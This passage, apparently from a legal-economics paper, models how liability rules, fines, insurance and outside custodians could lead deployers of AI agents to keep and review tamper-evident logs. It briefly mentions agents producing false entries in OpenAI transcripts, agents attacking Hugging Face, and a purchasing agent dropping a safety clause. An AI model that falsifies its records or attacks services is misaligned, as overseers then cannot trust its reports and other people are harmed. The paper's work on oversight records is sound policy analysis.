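Arlen and Kraakman object that an audit privilege removes a reason not to monitor but gives no reason to monitor. In the model, the deployer's only gain from protected records is the $8,000 it saves by having fewer accidents, minus the $5,000 the records cost. They also point out that a privilege can hide evidence against individual wrongdoers. If agent logs were privileged, prosecutors might be unable to use them against a manager who had read the spring alerts and ignored them.

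Taylor proposes a narrower version in *Encouraging Product Safety Testing by Applying the Privilege of Self-Critical Analysis*. Some US courts let organisations withhold frank internal reviews, such as minutes of hospital staff meetings about patient care. Taylor would extend this privilege to product safety tests, but only against claims for punitive damages.

In Taylor's example, tests cost a company 10 and have a 25% chance of cutting its accident costs from 300 to 100, an expected saving of 50. But testing also creates a 50% chance of a punitive award of 100. The company would lose 10 on average by testing, so it doesn't test, although the tests would have been worth 40 to society. Taylor's privilege would remove the punitive award from the company's calculation and leave compensation unchanged.

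Most of a deployer's incentive to stay ignorant comes from compensation rather than punitive damages. With punitive damages of $20 million included, the deployer paid $47,000 a year with records and $22,000 without. If Taylor's privilege cut the chance of proving knowledge with records from 5% back to 1%, the deployer would still pay $42,200 with records. Taylor's argument assumes strict liability, under which companies pay compensation regardless of what their files contain. That assumption fits a carmaker better than a company whose agent filled in a freight form.

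Taylor's privilege would also hide evidence from the people who most need it. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court refused in 1992 to protect routine safety reviews, partly because victims who must prove malice would face "a nearly insurmountable barrier". The judges doubted that companies would stop holding reviews, since carmakers had kept holding them after the Pinto verdict. Viscusi's account of General Motors suggests that the judges were too confident, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

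Many courts that recognise the privilege protect opinions but not facts, and Taylor complains that this would push engineers to write about "gut feelings". This line is easier to draw for AI agents. The log of what the agent read and did is fact, and the victim should have it. A manager's note on how to prevent a repeat is opinion, and a court could keep it out of the punitive damages claim if the company fixed the problem promptly, but not if the manager wrote "not worth fixing" and did nothing.

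A smaller fine is the better reward for openness, because the government gives up the money and the victim keeps the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbor for AI companies modelled on rules that reduce penalties for companies that find violations through audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. The EPA has had such a policy since the 1990s, and one of its campaigns shows that the discount depends on a credible threat against companies that don't come forward. Most rock-crushing businesses in Missouri, many of them small firms with no environmental staff, had skipped required emissions tests. The agency offered reduced penalties for three months, and 45 companies reported violations at 70 plants and paid about $20,000 each on average. It then pursued companies that had stayed silent, and the last of those cases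 settled for about $400,000.

### Insurance conditions

An insurer could require agent records without waiting for legislation. AIUC, a start-up that raised $15 million in 2025, combines a safety standard for agents, independent audits and insurance. Its co-founder Rune Kvist compared this to the discount drivers get for having airbags, according to Fortune (2025). The standard calls for logging AI processes, actions and outputs "where permitted", according to *What is AIUC-1*, a summary by the consultancy CompliancePoint. *Why continuous monitoring will define AI insurance*, a note by the law firm Browne Jacobson, argues that a yearly questionnaire gives an insurer too little information about software that keeps changing. It recommends audit logs and counts of how often people override the system.

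Airbags reduce injuries without making lawsuits easier to win, but agent records also help victims win, so in the model an insurer loses $16,000 a year by requiring them. Records might help the insurer recover money from others. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* predicts disputes in which a business blames the developer and the developer replies that the business set the agent up wrongly. A log could settle many of these, but the insurer would have to recover 44% of its payouts to break even.

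Under a presumption against deployers with missing logs, the insurer would pay $60,000 on a deployer without records and $36,000 on one with them. It could therefore offer a discount of up to $24,000 for keeping records, and a little over $5,000 would be enough to get a deployer to start. Yao similarly suggests using interaction logs to set premiums, and warns that insurance weakens the incentive to take care unless liability depends on specific safeguards.

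Many companies may have no cover for AI. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability and professional liability policies, often without customers noticing. Cyber insurers are also adapting their policies to agents, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). An uninsured deployer pays its own damages, so on the model's figures it again saves $21,000 by keeping no records.

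### Custody by an outsider

A deployer that must keep records may still delete them early. In the model, deleting records after 30 days cut the deployer's yearly cost from $41,000 to $19,400 without breaking any rule. Relying on the defendant to search for the only copy is a related danger, as with the crash data in Benavides v. Tesla.

One answer is to have an outside company hold an encrypted copy of the log that it couldn't read and the deployer couldn't destroy. Insurers might take on this job. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. But an insurer that pays claims against the meal maker would rather victims didn't find the log, so it would be a poor choice as the only custodian.

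A neutral custodian has a weaker version of the same conflict if the deployer pays its fees and can replace it. METR acknowledged facing similar pressure in the OpenAI investigation. The law could reduce this pressure by defining the custodian's duties and making the custodian answer directly to courts and regulators.

A cheaper arrangement leaves the content with the deployer. Its software computes a fingerprint of each record, a short string that changes completely if anybody alters a single letter, and sends only the fingerprint to the custodian. Each fingerprint is also computed from the one before it, so nobody can later remove or insert a record without breaking the chain. The fingerprints can prove tampering but can't restore a deleted file, so this arrangement would need a rule that a fingerprint without its file triggers the presumption against the deployer.

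### A minimum record for the purchasing agent

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) finds that neither the AI Act nor ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, specifies a format for an agent's log. It does cite a useful rule from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards. When an agent takes an action on its own initiative that matters for security, the log should record who approved the action, when, its exact details and its outcome.

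The specification below adapts that rule to the meal maker. It also draws on Yao's list and on the questions in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a checklist for the AI Act. Its questions include whether a log keeps full content or only details such as times, and whether it identifies outside components and their versions.

| Element | Minimum for the purchasing agent |
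|---|---|
| Trigger | Any edit to a safety clause, change of supplier, order above $10,000, refused command or human override |
| Fields | Instructions and saved notes in force; emails and pages the agent read; commands sent and text changed; model and software versions; permissions; name, time and decision of any approver |
| Retention | Three years, extended automatically when somebody complains |
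| Integrity | Commands copied from the contract system itself; a fingerprint sent to an outside custodian within minutes |
| Access | Safety staff at any time; the food regulator on request; an injured person by court order; a log of everyone who opens the file |

Keeping records for three years would cover most claims, because most US states give an injured person two or three years to sue. Copying commands from the contract system guards against false entries like those METR found in some of OpenAI's transcripts. If several agents share the work, somebody has to join up their logs. The Singapore Consensus gives this job to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. In the meal maker's case, that is probably the vendor.

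The Singapore Consensus also recommends that developers record agents' reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. This is hard to require of deployers because they often can't get the raw text, and an agent's reasoning is an unreliable account of what caused its actions. But raw reasoning did help METR work out why agents had attacked Hugging Face. A sensible compromise is to require deployers to store whatever summary or encrypted reasoning the provider supplies, and to let courts order the provider to decrypt the reasoning.

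### The duty to read

Nearly all the safety benefit of records comes from reading them. Suppose the deployer's yearly cost is $1,000 for storage and $4,000 for staff to read the logs. If nobody reads them, the chance of an accident stays at 1%, and the total cost to society is $101,000, slightly more than with no records. Victims would get more compensation, but the same number of people would get hurt.

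A law that requires deployers to store their logs shouldn't assume that busy employees will search through them. In theory, a deployer would choose to read its stored logs, because spending $4,000 would cut its expected damages by $24,000, but the employees who would do the reading don't pay the damages. The purchasing manager has other work to do, and a manager who opens an alert can later be blamed for ignoring it. Insurance also reduces the company's saving. In the original experiments on strategic ignorance, around half the participants didn't click a free button that would have shown them how their choice affected someone else.

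A log can also satisfy the law and be useless to its reader. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may meet part of the AI Act's recording duty and still fail to show that anyone could have overseen the system effectively. The purchasing manager wouldn't learn from ten thousand lines of technical codes that a peanut test had disappeared.

A duty to review should therefore specify which events someone must look at and how soon. Suppose that 40 of the agent's 2,000 contract edits a year touch a safety clause. Reviewing these for 15 minutes each takes ten hours, and reviewing 100 other edits, chosen at random, for five minutes each takes about eight more. At $100 an hour, the reviews cost about $1,800 a year. Software could raise the alerts, as the Singapore Consensus recommends, but a person should decide what to do about each one and record the decision. People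 then need to read only a small fraction of the log, which answers much of the complaint that reading everything would cost too much.

A duty to review logs also simplifies the legal question. The customer's lawyer would need to show only that an alert arrived on a certain date and nobody looked at it. The willful-blindness test is harder to meet because a manager who never opened the logs counts as merely indifferent.

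### Objections

Privacy law is the most serious objection in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. It also lets them keep data when a law requires it, and it limits the right to erasure when a company needs the data for a legal claim. A European record-keeping law would therefore remove most of the conflict for the meal maker, whose agent mostly handles suppliers' names and email addresses. An American law wouldn't help as much, because only a duty under EU or member-state law counts as a legal obligation under the GDPR. A company that operates in both places would have to justify the storage on other grounds.

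The conflict is sharper for an agent that talks to patients or answers calls to a crisis line, because it receives some of the most private data people have. The law could require deployers to keep the agent's instructions, versions, permissions and actions for the full period, but conversations for only a few weeks unless somebody reports harm. Some victims whose injuries appear late would lose evidence, but that may be acceptable to avoid a permanent record of such private conversations.

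Stored data can also leak. Suppose that keeping full records adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a $5 million breach, which costs $5,000 a year on average. Records would then cost the deployer $46,000, still less than the $60,000 it would pay without them under the presumption or the $70,000 under the fine. The safe harbor would no longer make keeping records the cheaper choice, because its $3,000 advantage is smaller than the $5,000 breach cost. Encryption, a short list of triggers and a fixed deletion date would all make a breach less likely or less harmful.

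Small deployers have a fair complaint about cost, because storing and reading logs costs roughly the same whether an agent's mistakes could do $10 million of damage or $100,000. At $5,000 a year, and with four accidents in ten prevented, records benefit society only if an accident would cause more than $1.25 million in harm. A florist whose agent reorders ribbon should have no duty to log those orders. But the exemption should depend on what the agent is allowed to do rather than on company size, because a two-person food business can put a customer in intensive care as easily as a large one can. Software vendors could also build the minimum record into their products, spreading the engineering cost over thousands of customers.

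The hardest objection to answer is that staff will move work to tools that keep no records, as brokers did when they texted clients from their own phones. An employee could paste the cumin contract into a personal chatbot account, or run an agent on a laptop. *Right to History* (2026) notes that when an agent runs on someone's own hardware, no provider controls the log, and the same person acts as provider, deployer and overseer. It proposes software that gives that person a complete, tamper-evident record, which helps if they want one but doesn't stop them from working without it.

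A company can block much of this in the system where the action takes effect. For example, the meal maker's contract system could reject edits from any software that doesn't identify itself and attach a record. An employee could still ask a private chatbot which clauses to cut and then delete them by hand, but the customer's lawyer could then question the employee under oath.

### Which rules work together

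Some rules that are too weak to reverse the incentive alone can do so in combination. The table shows what the deployer pays under each, and what victims recover once the deployer has chosen the cheaper option.

| Rule | Without records | With records | Victims recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | $20,000 | $41,000 | $20,000 of $100,000 |
| $500,000 fine, 10% chance of detection | $70,000 | $41,000 | $36,000 of $60,000 |
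| Presumption that raises s0 to 0.6 | $60,000 | $41,000 | $36,000 of $60,000 |
| Safe harbor that lowers s1 to 0.2 | $20,000 | $17,000 | $12,000 of $60,000 |
| $500,000 fine, 2% chance of detection | $30,000 | $41,000 | $20,000 of $100,000 |
| Presumption that raises s0 to 0.35 | $35,000 | $41,000 | $35,000 of $100,000 |
| Both of the last two together | $45,000 | $41,000 | $36,000 of $60,000 |

A regulator with few inspectors and a court with a cautious presumption could together make the deployer keep records, though neither could alone. Adding the safe harbor to a strong fine would be wasteful, because the fine already makes the deployer keep records and the safe harbor would only take $24,000 a year from victims.

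Fines work best where the dangerous actions are few and easy to define and inspectors already visit, as in food, medicine, aviation and finance. A presumption is better for the many agent actions that nobody listed in advance, such as posting a false statement about a competitor. It works only if victims know they have been harmed and can find out who did it, and the defendant can pay. Where deployers are small, a legislature could require insurance for agents that perform dangerous actions. The presumption would then give insurers a reason to demand logs from companies with too little money to fear a lawsuit.

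Legal protection is most useful for near misses, which outsiders seldom hear about. If the purchasing manager had noticed the dropped clauses in the spring and reported them to the food regulator, a rule could bar anyone from using that report to claim punitive damages. But the log of the spring edits should still be available, because the customer would need it to show that the company had been warned.

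For the meal maker, a reasonable package would start with a record-keeping mandate for safety clauses, enforced by the food regulator, and a duty to review the records. A presumption would cover everything else the agent does, and the regulator would reduce fines for companies that report and fix problems. If a legislature could pass only one of these measures, the presumption would be the best choice for companies that can pay damages. It needs no new inspectors, compensates the person who was hurt, and lets a deployer keep no records if it is willing to pay for the consequences.
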